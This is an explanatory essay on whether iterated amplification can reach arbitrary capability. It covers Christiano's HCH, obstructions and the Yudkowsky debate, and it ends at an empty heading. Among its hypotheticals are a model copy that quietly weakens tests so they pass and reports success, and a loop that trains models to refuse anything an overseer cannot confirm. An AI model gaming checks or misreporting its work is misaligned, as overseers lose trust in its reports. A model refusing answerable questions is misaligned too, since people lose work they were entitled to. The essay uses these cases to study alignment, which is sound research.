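# Can iterated amplification reach arbitrary capability?

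## The question and the ideas it rests on

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for making a question-answering system stronger by training it on answers it produced through longer work. Many copies of the system break a hard question into easier ones, answer those and combine the answers. Developers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the new system. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in the 2010s. If every round adds some ability and nothing stops the rounds, the process might reach any level of ability, but nobody has shown that it would.

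Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, raised the problem in a short comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, posted no later than May 2026. His impression was that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not reason well enough for iterated amplification to carry them to arbitrary levels of capability, even though developers have trained them on nearly everything people have written. AI companies instead get most of their gains from training in which a program checks the model's answers. Dai asked whether this impression was wrong and, if it was right, what the cause was. It might be the models' architecture or the way developers train them. It might be a limit of human reasoning, in which case even an ideal team of people working by the same method would stall. Or it might be a limit of reasoning itself, in which case iteration alone could not raise any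 reasoner to arbitrary capability.

### How the loop works

In Christiano's own example, someone has twenty seconds and a question-answering system to find out whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When asked directly, the system returns "I don't know." The person then asks smaller questions and learns that solubility can be quantified by measuring how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of table salt or 2 kilograms of table sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble (5.6 times, on these numbers).

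*Decomposition* means splitting a question into subquestions and combining their answers. *Amplification* is the broader term for any use of many calls to a reasoner, with time and tools, that gives better answers than a single call. Other ways to amplify a reasoner include taking the most common of fifty answers, letting it write notes before it answers, and connecting it to a calculator. Most of the theory concerns decomposition, because a person can split the subquestions again. If the question about sugar turns out to be too hard, it can have subquestions of its own.

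It's worth looking at who contributed what in the example. The system supplied a definition and two figures that it already held. The person supplied the plan and the division. No new measurement entered at any point. Suppose now that the system had no figure for the solubility of sugar. Putting the same question to a second copy would not help, since the copies all hold the same facts. But the system might hold a bartender's recipe for rich syrup, which is two parts sugar to one part water by weight, and from that a person could work out that a litre of water takes roughly 2 kilograms. So decomposition can produce answers that the system did not have in store, provided that they follow from things it did have. How far this goes is a large part of the dispute. (In a loop that runs without people, the model also has to supply the plan, and it may be worse at that than at recalling figures.)

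The amplified system is slow. It took three successful calls and a person's attention to answer a question about salt. *Distillation* is meant to make answering faster. Developers collect many questions with the amplified system's answers and train a new model to produce those answers in a single call. The new model should then answer "sugar" immediately. It should also do well on comparisons that were not in its training set, since otherwise it would only repeat answers the developers already had.

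*Iterated amplification* alternates amplification and distillation. The new model replaces the old one, so a comparison that used to take several calls now takes one and can be used as a single step in answering larger questions. For example, a person working out how to separate a mixture of salt and sugar with as little water as possible no longer has to start with the meaning of solubility.

Christiano named the idealised version of this process HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who may consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could run HCH. If each person asks three subquestions, there are 3²⁰ people twenty levels down, or about 3.5 billion.

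Distillation is supposed to give a model the abilities of the tree without having to run all of it. Suppose training copies the amplified system perfectly each time. The model from round one then matches a tree with one level of helpers. In round two, a person consults that model three times, and the model trained on the results matches a tree with two levels. After twenty rounds, the model matches a tree with billions of people in its bottom row, although no training answer took more than three calls to the previous model. Real training is not perfect, and a mistake in one round's model can turn up in the answers that train the next. The idealisation is still useful, because if a tree of people could not do some task even with unlimited copies, there is little reason to expect success from a loop that aims to approximate that tree.

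Not every amplification scheme approximates a tree. The structure is a line if each reasoner can ask only one question of one helper. A scheme that only gives the reasoner more facts has no helpers. An argument about what HCH can do therefore does not necessarily apply to every scheme called amplification.

### Language models in the place of people

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program can generate whole answers by drawing one token after another from these probabilities.

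A model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens, mostly written by people, and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The resulting *base model* continues a text roughly as a human writer might have. Because a base model roughly imitates human reasoners, a loop built on one roughly imitates HCH, which connects Dai's worry about models to his worry about people.

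A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. It works as a small amplification because each extra token is another call to the network, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Developers distill this amplification if they train the model to give the same conclusion without the steps.

However, a model's written steps may not be what produces its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues) introduces two measures: how much the reasoning tokens affect the final answer, and whether a verifier can reach an answer from the reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers does not guarantee good results on either. A chain of reasoning could be easy to check yet have no influence on the answer, or it could determine the answer while omitting steps a reader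 would need. This may matter little to someone who only wants correct answers, but it matters more for amplification by decomposition, where the final answer is supposed to depend on the subanswers and a person is supposed to be able to inspect them.

The training Dai contrasted with amplification is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Developers pick tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model writes many attempts, the program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yu and colleagues describe RLVR on chains of thought as a standard part of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining.

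RLVR and iterated amplification both take an answer that required a lot of computation and train the model to reach it more easily. They differ in where the training signal comes from. In RLVR, it comes from a checker, which is an *outside signal*, meaning information that the reasoner did not produce itself. In the pure form of iterated amplification, the model learns only from its own amplified version. If all the copies share a plausible but wrong belief about, say, negative exponents, the amplified answers will probably contain it and distillation will pass it on. A checker with the right result would reject those answers.

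The industry's preference for RLVR is only weak evidence that amplification fails. A company with a cheap and reliable way to mark answers in mathematics and code would use it even if amplification also worked, so long as amplification cost more per unit of improvement. An older comment by Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, offers several explanations for a similar gap. Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model had described training on human ratings, and Dai observed that AI companies were building systems to answer questions about texts of a million tokens or more, which people can hardly check, without using amplification or debate (a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge) to supervise them. He suggested that human ratings might still work well enough, that the companies might not have invested in the alternatives, or that the alternatives might be unworkable or too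 expensive. We can't tell which explanation is right from what companies deploy, and the same is true of the newer observation about RLVR. Experiments on the loop itself would be better evidence.

### What each of Dai's three faults would mean

Supporters of the method would be most encouraged to find that the fault lies in language models, since developers could try to fix it. One possible fault is that a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. A person who works on a problem for a month develops better intuitions about it, whereas the model only has a longer text to read. If this is why amplification stalls, the obstacle is an engineering problem, and HCH with real people might have gone much further.

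If the problem is human reasoning, training models to imitate human writing more accurately won't help. Some ideas may not be divisible into pieces that a person can grasp in a short sitting, or people may be bad at finding the pieces. In either case, the loop would need to start from something that reasons better than people do, and training on human text is not an obvious way to get it.

The claim about reasoning itself is much stronger because it covers every possible starting point. One person who replied to Dai leaned toward this claim, arguing that thinking cannot make up for missing evidence.

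The same evidence can bear more strongly on one of these claims than on another. A ceiling on all reasoning would apply to both people and models, so a single reasoner that kept improving without limit or outside help would refute it. A hundred language models that stalled would not establish it, because they might all share the same fixable defect. People who stall are somewhat better evidence about models, since models learn many of their habits from human writing. That inference is still weak, because a model trained with RLVR may have picked up ways of reasoning that no person wrote down. More than one fault could also be present at once.

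### Three meanings of "arbitrary capability"

Dai's question is also difficult because "arbitrary" can mean at least three things, so people who seem to disagree about amplification are sometimes answering different questions.

On the most generous reading, a capability counts if the system could compute the right answer *in principle*, with as many calls as it likes, whether or not anyone could build it. For example, a tree of people who know only the rules of chess could play it perfectly. Each person lists the legal moves in one position, gives each resulting position to a copy, asks who wins from there with best play, and picks the move with the best result. The rules on draws keep every game finite, so the process eventually ends. But there are more than 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions, so at one call per position and a billion calls per second, it would take over 10²³ years.

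On the *practical* reading, the question is what the loop can reach with computation and training that somebody could pay for. Distillation matters a lot here, because a model that learns to judge positions directly does not need to search the whole tree. The standard is also lower, since a system can play far better than any person without playing perfectly, and for most purposes that would be enough. A negative answer to the practical question leaves the in-principle question open, as chess again shows, but a loop that fails in principle also fails in practice.

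The remaining sense adds a condition about what the system does with its ability. Christiano proposed amplification as a way to train safe systems. People find it very hard to specify precisely what they want from a powerful AI system, and they cannot reliably judge work that is beyond them. He suggested defining a step that makes a system slightly better and repeating it, with the amplified system helping the *overseer*, the person or system that judges outputs during training. Whether the system still behaves well after many such steps is a separate question from whether its ability grows.

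Suppose, for example, that a loop splits large programming jobs into parts, and that after many rounds the distilled model can write almost any program. Along the way, a copy is given the subtask of making a set of tests pass, and it does this by quietly weakening the tests. The copy above it receives a report that all tests pass and builds on that. If nobody catches this, distillation trains the habit into the next model. The practical answer here is "yes", since the loop produced a very able programmer, but the operators still don't have what they wanted.

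A loop could also fail in the opposite way, by training its models to return "I don't know" whenever an overseer cannot confirm every step. Such models might stay honest and harmless through any number of rounds and still be unable to answer the question about salt and sugar.

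## 2014 to 2017: Christiano defines amplification and what would stop it

Christiano came to amplification in December 2014 while looking for a way to oversee an AI system that might become smarter than the person judging it. He suggested a process he called bootstrapping, in which a weak agent could oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time, the smarter agent could then oversee the next, and so on. The formal version appears in his *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay first posted in October 2016. He argued there that imitating people would not be enough, because we also want systems to improve on human judgment. Whether amplification can reach arbitrary capability depends on where repeating the amplifying step leads, so he first had to define that step exactly.

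### Chains and dividing lines

A *policy* is a rule that gives an output for every input. If a policy A runs in one second, its amplification, A⁺, is whatever people can do in one day with access to A. They may run any number of copies of A, let the copies talk to each other, use other tools, or ignore A and think for themselves. Christiano chose the second and the day for concreteness, and all that matters is that A⁺ may be far slower than A. Amplification can start from the empty policy, ∅, which never does anything, so ∅⁺ is what people can do in a day from scratch.

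A⁺ takes a day, so it is too slow to use as a building block for the next round. The definition therefore also includes a class 𝒜 of efficient policies, such as those a ten-layer neural network can compute. Distillation has to produce a policy in that class.

The last ingredient is a way to compare policies. A ⪰ B means we would be at least as happy with A as with B in every situation we think might arise in practice. The comparison covers behaviour as well as ability, so a model that writes better programs but secretly weakens the tests does not rank above an honest one that writes worse programs. It is also strict, so if one policy is better at chemistry and another at contract law, neither ranks above the other.

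A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some B in 𝒜 is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. In other words, there is a chain of efficient policies from A to C in which the amplification of each one is at least as good as the next. The model that could look up solubilities, the model that compares salt and sugar directly and a model that plans how to separate them could be three links in such a chain. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅. (Christiano's own summary has each policy "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that this is a weaker condition when some policies are incomparable, and that the definition needs "at least as good".)

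Chris Leong objected, also in a comment, that a policy can be worse than another and still amplify better. Suppose distillation could produce either a model that answers most questions well but asks useless subquestions, or one that gives poor direct answers but is very good at splitting questions up. The second might eventually lead to much greater capability. The definition counts every policy reachable through that model, but gives developers no way to find it. So C can count as reachable even though ordinary training might never follow the chain of models that leads there.

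An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into a lower and an upper part such that no policy in the lower part has an amplification at least as good as any policy in the upper part. Saying that an obstruction exists is a strong claim, because it rules out every chain from the lower part to the upper part.

Reachability and obstructions are dual. For any two different policies A and C, either a chain leads from A to C or some obstruction has A below it and C above it, but never both. Suppose there is no chain. Put A and everything reachable from A in the lower part, and everything else, including C, in the upper part. If a lower policy B had an amplification at least as good as some upper policy D, then D would be reachable from A and would already be in the lower part. So the division is an obstruction. Now suppose there is an obstruction with A below it and C above it. Any chain from A to C would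 have a first member in the upper part, and the member just before it would be a lower policy whose amplification is at least as good as an upper policy. An obstruction excludes this, so there is no chain.

Because of this duality, Christiano wanted research to produce both a procedure that reaches many policies and an obstruction which implies that the procedure can't reach any more. He recommended searching for both at once. Each obstruction is specific to a procedure, and may not apply if someone finds a better way to organise the copies. A single obstruction would therefore not establish Dai's strongest possibility, a limit on all reasoning.

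### Four ways to amplify a policy

Christiano gave four example schemes, each more powerful than the one before. In the first, one copy of A reads the input and writes a hint for another copy, the leader, which reads the input and the hint and then responds. This gives a modest gain, because the pair has twice as long to think as a single copy and it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that is better than nothing.

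The second scheme lets the leader create any number of helpers, question them, and copy one that has built up useful context. The hint was a special case of this, with one helper and one fixed question. Now the leader can base a question on the previous answer, as the person did in the salt example. But the helpers can't delegate, so every subquestion has to be small enough for one copy to answer.

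Recursion, the third scheme, removes that restriction by letting every helper create helpers of its own. Christiano also let messages contain pointers, which are short labels that stand for something stored elsewhere. In his version, they point to other agents. An agent might hold the first sentence of a book and a pointer to an agent that holds the rest. Anyone with a pointer to the first agent can pass on the whole book without reading it. Ought, a research non-profit that worked on splitting up reasoning, reviewed such schemes in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* and gave the example of sorting a list of a million elements. Without pointers, the workers could not begin, because nobody could communicate the list to the first worker.

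The fourth scheme, which Christiano called universal amplification, adds fast, exact calculation by giving the agents a large external memory and letting them run programs on it. The input goes into the memory, and the leader learns only where to find it. Any agent can write a program, run it and see the result. The leader can also submit a program's result as the final output, so the output can be far longer than anything an agent could write or read.

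A system with the fourth scheme can run any program. Ought pointed out that recursion, or even a simple sequence of workers, is enough for this once there are pointers to data. Each worker can do one step of a universal Turing machine, an abstract device that can carry out any computation by repeatedly reading a symbol, consulting a fixed table of rules, writing a symbol and moving one place along a tape. The worker needs to see only the current place on the tape and doesn't need to understand the computation.

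If "arbitrary capability" means capability in principle, then amplification can reach it with few further assumptions. Somebody still has to supply the right program and whatever facts it needs, and the workers have to be reliable. If each worker gets a step right 99.99% of the time, the chance of completing 100,000 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 22,000, unless voting or some other method removes the errors. For this reason, Ought argued for amplifying reliability along with capability.

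Christiano didn't count this as success, because ⪰ ranks agents by how happy we are with them, and we can be happy with A⁺ only if it behaves well. Clerks with good intentions can still carry out the steps of an unfamiliar program that behaves badly. Suppose the program searches through millions of business plans for the one with the highest projected profit. The winner may be a plan that defrauds customers, even if every clerk is honest, because no clerk considers the plan as a whole. In a reply printed in Eliezer Yudkowsky's critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Christiano agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if it improves capability without doing so.

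He had already made this distinction in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where he compared his proposal to DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by the network, and training then teaches the network to predict the move the search will choose. A better network improves the search, which gives the network a better target to imitate. This is iterated amplification with search as the amplifying step. Christiano took it as a proof of concept for the loop, but he thought that using the same search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He had more hope for a step that lets a policy "think longer", if the policy started out close to aligned.

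The comparison also leaves out the outside signal that Go provides, which matters for capability. A commenter noted that somebody eventually wins each game, even if both sides play badly, and that this result keeps the network's judgments tied to reality. A loop that answers questions by splitting them up has no such signal. A reply in the same discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense better grounded than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

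### The fixed point Ω

What happens if people keep amplifying? Christiano used H for the behaviour of a person together with all the tools they have other than A. An amplification procedure is then a simple computation F that calls H and A as subroutines:

A⁺ = F(H, A)

If we start from the empty policy ∅, the first step gives ∅⁺ = F(H, ∅), which calls only H because ∅ contributes nothing. The second gives ∅⁺⁺ = F(H, ∅⁺) = F(H, F(H, ∅)), which again calls only H. The same substitution works at every later step. So after any number of amplifications, the result is something that copies of H could have done together, although the number of calls grows exponentially.

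If the sequence converges, its limit is a policy that another round of amplification does not change. Christiano called this fixed point Ω, where Ω⁺ = Ω. No computer could run Ω, because it has no last level, but F and H describe it completely. It is very similar to HCH, which Christiano had introduced in January 2016 in a post he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018).

Ω matters because it is a ceiling. Assume that a better policy never has a worse amplification, and that Ω is at least as good as doing nothing. Now follow any chain that starts from ∅. If a policy B in the chain is no better than Ω, then B⁺ is no better than Ω⁺, which is Ω itself. The next policy in the chain is no better than B⁺, so it too is no better than Ω. The chain started below Ω and can therefore never rise above it, and any policy in 𝒜 that does something Ω can't do is unreachable. The line between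 what Ω can match and what it can't is itself an obstruction. (The first assumption is what Leong's objection puts in doubt. If a worse policy can amplify better, a chain might get past Ω by way of a policy that looks like a step back.)

Convergence also requires what Christiano described only as "simple ergodicity assumptions". Roughly, as a tree gets deeper, what happens at the bottom should stop affecting the top. This fails if every person passes the question on unchanged, because then nobody does any work. Another commenter worried about strange fixed points, such as an answer so persuasive that whoever receives it returns the same answer. Christiano agreed that when chains of questions can go on forever, H alone doesn't determine HCH and there is a whole class of solutions. He thought ruling out the bad ones would take work, and he would not count on a training method to find a good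 one by itself.

Even if Ω is well-behaved, we can't infer much from it about what trained models achieve. A version of HCH built from a learned predictor of human answers can't be more capable than the predictor, and Christiano's intuition was that it probably wouldn't even match the predictor. He also couldn't calculate what Ω can do. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* objects that such an analysis would have to model people as reasoners with limited computation, and that a scheme like HCH would not work under any existing model of agents.

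### A function that nobody can hear in time

Christiano constructed an obstruction to show that they can exist. In his example, a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every finite string of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person at one bit per second, after which the person gives the value. Amplification runs for N seconds.

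Let the lower part contain every policy that someone could implement with a table of f for all strings of up to N bits. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any policy A in the lower part. By definition, the table is enough to replace every call to A.
2. During amplification, a person has N seconds and so hears at most N bits. The table is therefore enough to replace the person as well.
3. A⁺ is a computation that calls only A and the person. The table can replace both, so it is enough to implement A⁺, and so is any efficient policy that merely reproduces what A⁺ does.
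4. The values of a random function are independent of each other. The table therefore contains no information about f on a string of N + 1 bits, and a policy that has only the table can do no better there than toss a coin.

The empty policy needs no table, so it starts in the lower part. Each round of amplification and distillation leaves the loop there, so running more rounds doesn't help.

With N = 3, there are 14 strings of one to three bits. Many copies could ask about all 14 at once and write down the values. But none of them hears a fourth bit, so they can't learn the values for the 16 strings of four bits. Passing notes doesn't help, because a second copy who receives a note with the first three bits still has to take in those three before the fourth, and runs out of time. Giving every copy a fourth second would help, but the same problem would recur at five bits.

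The proof depends mostly on f being random. If f instead reported whether a string contains an odd number of ones, people who can each take in only three bits could handle a string of any length. They would split it into short pieces, report odd or even for each piece, and combine the reports in the same way. Knowledge that nobody can put into words probably falls somewhere between a random function and this odd-or-even function, and the proof can't be used to determine where.

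Step 4 also leaves open whether the missing values matter. The argument shows that the loop never obtains them, but this is an obstruction in terms of ⪰ only if we would be happier with a policy that had them. In the first of three cases Christiano distinguished, the values are just random bits, which don't matter because any other random bits would be as good.

The function might instead encode important information about the person's values. This worry is more realistic than it may seem, because a day with someone could be too short to work out what they value, however clever the investigator is. Christiano did not think it was a serious problem, because a system could still grasp that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control of what they build, and don't want their system to fall behind its competitors. It could learn the rest later by interacting with people.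 A commenter, Дмитрий Зеленский, objected that a machine that thinks much faster than people and lacks a nuanced idea of "terrible" could do catastrophic damage in the meantime. Christiano had conceded part of this, saying that such a system would have to be especially conservative or risk doing terrible things in the short term.

The worst of the three cases, and the only one that would put a real limit on capability, is that f encodes information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. For example, a forecaster who has watched the weather in one valley for thirty years might base her judgment about tomorrow on more of the recent record than anyone could read to her in a day. A system trained directly on the valley's weather might acquire the same skill. An amplified system would lack it, and could lose out to the other system no matter how long the loop ran.

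### The relativity textbook

General relativity is a fairer test than a random function because it has a lot of structure and people learn it in steps. Christiano asked whether Ω could write a very good textbook about it if H were a person who had never encountered calculus and had only one day.

There may be no sequence of lessons that takes a copy from no calculus to general relativity in a day, and when the day ends, they lose everything they learned except their notes. So the natural approach, having at least one copy learn the theory and then write, may not work. The textbook would then have to come from a group in which nobody understands its subject. The understanding would be spread over many people, who would still have to produce individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

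Some of the work looks manageable. A person can check that one line of a derivation follows from the previous line by a stated rule without understanding the whole derivation. It is harder to see how the group would notice that an explanation of curved spacetime is accurate but will mislead a student, because that judgment seems to require someone who understands the whole idea. The group could also run a program that simulates a physicist, if it had one, but that brings back the problem of clerks carrying out a procedure they can't assess.

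Christiano called this a hard problem. He thought the most interesting obstruction to study was concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy of H to understand. He suggested studying it with people, because any amplification procedure that reaches a task also describes how copies of H could do that task together. Nobody can design a procedure that reaches the textbook without finding a way for people to collaborate on it. He also thought capability amplification looked less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and better suited to researchers with a philosophical focus than to those in machine learning.

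Christiano was nonetheless fairly optimistic about the textbook itself. Under the reposted *Humans Consulting HCH*, a commenter called cousin_it asked what a ten-level tree could do if each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked him to describe how the people at each level would spend their day.

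## 2018 and 2019: can many short-lived reasoners understand what none of them does?

Christiano challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to name a bottleneck that a system built by amplification could not pass. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* contains Yudkowsky's answer, a stricter version of the relativity textbook example, along with Christiano's replies. In Yudkowsky's version, each copy of an agent runs for at most one day in total. The agent is clever but starts out knowing only arithmetic, and by evening it can understand algebra. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

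*Hessian-free optimisation* is a way of training a neural network that uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). For a network with a million weights, that table would have a trillion entries. Yudkowsky admitted that the method was already out of fashion, but he chose it because he could think of no everyday picture that explains it. People can partly understand second derivatives by thinking about acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

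He added the condition that the agents may not succeed merely by operating a Turing machine that runs a smarter AI. Without this condition, the test would be easy in principle, because clerks with a shared memory can run any program. Yudkowsky compared agents in that role to an immortal dog trained to work the machine.

The one-day limit was part of Christiano's plan as Yudkowsky understood it. Training needs many examples of people at work, and developers could not collect enough if each person had to work for a month. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever discover fire or the wheel. He had much less doubt about "a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos", which he believed could do nice things. His objection is therefore more to short lives and modest starting ability than to collaboration.

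Christiano wanted to settle the matter by experiment. He thought people with moderate training could probably learn a fair way to break up a task like this one, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared and was told they had not.

### Go with and without a winner

Yudkowsky also gave an argument about Go that doesn't depend on how long anyone lives. He imagined a recurrent neural network, which feeds its internal state back into itself and so can spend any number of steps on a position. Suppose its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps. It could then run the first network for another 200 steps from there and train the second to jump to the new state.

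This goes wrong if, as Yudkowsky stipulated, the original network can't get arbitrarily better by running for longer. If its evaluation of a position stops changing after 500 steps, and it then plays like a decent amateur, the loop will produce a network that plays at that level immediately. If the settled evaluation treats some losing move as a good one, further rounds will reproduce the mistake, because the loop has no outside measure of how well the network is playing. In Christiano's terms, this loop's fixed point is a mediocre Go player.

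Christiano had used AlphaGo Zero as his model case, but only half of its training is amplification and distillation. In that half, its *prior*, which suggests moves, learns to predict what the tree search will choose. In the other half, its *value function*, which estimates who will win, learns from the final results of games the program plays against itself, and the rules of Go determine those results.

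Suppose the value function wrongly rates a certain corner formation as winning. The search will steer towards that formation, and the prior will learn to do the same. But the program will then lose games with this formation, the value function will learn from those losses, and later searches will avoid it. If developers instead trained the value function only on the search's own estimates, the mistake could last much longer.

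Yudkowsky and Christiano drew different lessons from AlphaGo Zero. For Yudkowsky, it works because researchers understand tree search as an algorithm they can keep extending, and because the search ends in a precise score. The trained network approximates a longer search with less computation. In his view, this doesn't imply that a reasoner without a score would improve in the same way. Christiano was more interested in the loop itself, which could run on any improvement step that preserves alignment, without anyone first writing down a reward for everything they care about.

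The missing score is also the reason to want amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose it for tasks whose objectives are hard to specify or whose results people can't judge directly. They describe their method as closely related to Expert Iteration, the kind of training that AlphaGo Zero uses, but they build the training signal by combining solutions to easier subproblems. It would be odd to fault the method for lacking a score in fields that have none, but it still lacks what the score provides in Go.

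In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where Christiano had conceded that the Go program is better grounded, Gurkenglas suggested that amplification is grounded too, because a person at the bottom of the tree has to answer without any helper. Charlie Steiner replied that this is true when people produce the training data, but that it doesn't ground a model that simulates the process by itself. A simulated discussion of monetary policy, for example, has no winner and ends in whatever the participants conclude.

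Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified is already capable of becoming very smart in the limit. Christiano mostly accepted this condition but disagreed with him about whether people meet it. He agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but said this wasn't a strong objection because people, even those who have only a short time each, will eventually converge to good enough answers.

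### What could stand in for an expert

A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* made the disagreement more precise with the example of working out how to upload a human brain and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter argued that, however people divide this problem, solving it would take the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist, who would have to gather new knowledge and build on it. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year.

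The commenter thought that they probably could, since a scientist with a week might catch up on earlier work in a day or two and still have time to add to it. But the commenter didn't expect ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years of thinking time in total, to match a single scientist with a week, unless they acted as mere parts of a machine. So a tree could fail at ten minutes per person and succeed at one week. Nobody had evidence about where in that range the change would come, or whether the one day in Yudkowsky's test is enough.

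Christiano responded to the general worry by asking what an expert has that a group of short-lived people couldn't replace. He discussed at least three candidates.

One is formal knowledge, such as calculus. Christiano claimed that a group can distribute anything that people can formalise. A worker who knows only algebra can apply the rule that turns x³ into 3x², and another can check the first one's work. The group can even divide up a theory. If the theory is that reality is the unique object that satisfies constraints A and B, one person can represent A and another B. On this view, intuition mainly helps a mathematician reach quickly what the formal rules would reach slowly. That seems right for using calculus, but it's less clear for inventing it, since there were no rules to distribute yet.

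Christiano also suggested that a group could replace a stroke of creative insight with a search, in which many people propose ideas and a much larger process evaluates each one. He warned that a big enough search might turn up a proposal that fools the evaluators, so the approach would depend on whether they can evaluate securely. A different commenter objected that a search may not cover the possibilities, for instance if a solution involves continuous quantities with no obvious way to divide them into steps. Christiano replied that the group could pick candidates at random.

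Picking at random can take a huge number of tries. If an idea needs ten independent lucky guesses, each with a one in a hundred chance, the group should expect to try about 10²⁰ candidates. Christiano didn't count this against the scheme, because distillation means that nobody runs the whole tree. A more wasteful process mostly means more rounds. If each round doubles the number of candidates the system can cover, 67 rounds are enough for 10²⁰. But the final model would have to name the best of 10²⁰ candidates in a single call, which is more or less the insight that the search was meant to replace. Christiano expected the rate of progress to depend mainly on what the underlying machine learning can learn. This moves the difficulty from amplification to distillation, where it may or may not be smaller.

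Christiano treated skills that come from experience differently, and accepted that amplification loses some of them. The forecaster who has watched one valley for thirty years can't pass on her judgment in short messages. He replied that nobody should expect amplification to contain facts about the world without contact with it. Its purpose is to find a good policy for handling data as they come in. If somebody gives the group the valley's records, it may be able to relearn forecasting from scratch. The question is then whether people who had never trained at a task could still work it out.

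This reply is a large concession, because it means that the loop was never supposed to reach arbitrary capability without outside information, at least for abilities that depend on how the world happens to be. Christiano defended the narrower claim that thinking alone can reach arbitrarily good ways of *using* information. The random function from his own obstruction doesn't refute that claim, since its values are also facts that one has to look up.

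### Knowledge too large to hand over

The same commenter who had doubts about search gave what is probably the best argument against dividing up scientific work. Some procedures have a small state, meaning that a short record contains everything the next worker needs. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, keeps all its progress in one table of numbers, so a new worker can take the table, carry out one step and pass it on. The commenter thought creative science was different, because a researcher keeps in mind where the work stands, what she has tried and how promising each abandoned idea looked, and she can't compress that much. A successor might spend a whole week absorbing it and then vanish without having added anything.

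Ought describes a scheme in which workers act one after another and each leaves notes for the next, which works as long as people can read and write the notes in the time they have. As a rough calculation, suppose that every worker has 40 hours, and that each hour of new work adds one minute of reading for everyone who comes later. After 2,400 hours of accumulated work, a little more than one person's working year, the reading alone takes 40 hours. Later workers then have no time to add anything, however long the chain is.

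The obvious solution is to keep the notes in a shared memory, where workers could look up the parts they need without reading everything. Christiano proposed something similar, with the state spread over many agents, and said it was an open question whether this works. It would fail if the important judgments require one agent to hold most of the state in mind. For example, a researcher may notice that an odd result from March explains a failure from October only because she remembers both. A group could compare every pair of notes, which takes about 500,000 checks for a thousand notes, but comparing every triple takes about 166 million, and somebody still has to recognise the connection.

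The commenter's other example was a game tree. If each agent explores one line of play and reports only to the agent above, a discovery in one branch can't help the agents in another. Human players use discoveries this way all the time. A Go player may realise halfway through her analysis that a group of stones she had counted as safe can be killed, and then re-examine every other variation. Christiano replied that an agent in one branch could rerun the whole of the other branch as a subquestion. This is extremely wasteful, but distillation again means that the full computation doesn't have to be run.

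He then asked whether modern science had developed any understanding that can't be compressed, in the sense that many short-lived people couldn't divide it among themselves and still use it to answer questions. Yudkowsky had offered calculus in an earlier discussion, but Christiano rejected it because calculus can be formalised. The request was reasonable, but a lack of good examples wouldn't prove much. Knowledge that people can't put into words is hard to show in a written discussion, and anyone who describes an example precisely enough to convince Christiano has partly formalised it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his newsletter, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, and was optimistic that experiments would show whether this is true.

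In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu (2018) considered a very similar case, in which HCH built from someone who doesn't know calculus has to work out how to build a rocket. Zhu had discussed the proposal with Christiano at length, and Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu thought the task would be hard for *weak HCH*, in which people can only ask questions and receive answers. In *strong HCH*, which is what Christiano had come to mean by the term, people can also talk to each other directly and use a shared memory. The memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the people would act as workers in a larger system, like ants in a colony. Zhu was still confused about how this would work in detail. Strong HCH also comes very close to what Yudkowsky had ruled out, because the workers, like ants, wouldn't understand what the whole system was doing.

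### The dispute about Ramanujan

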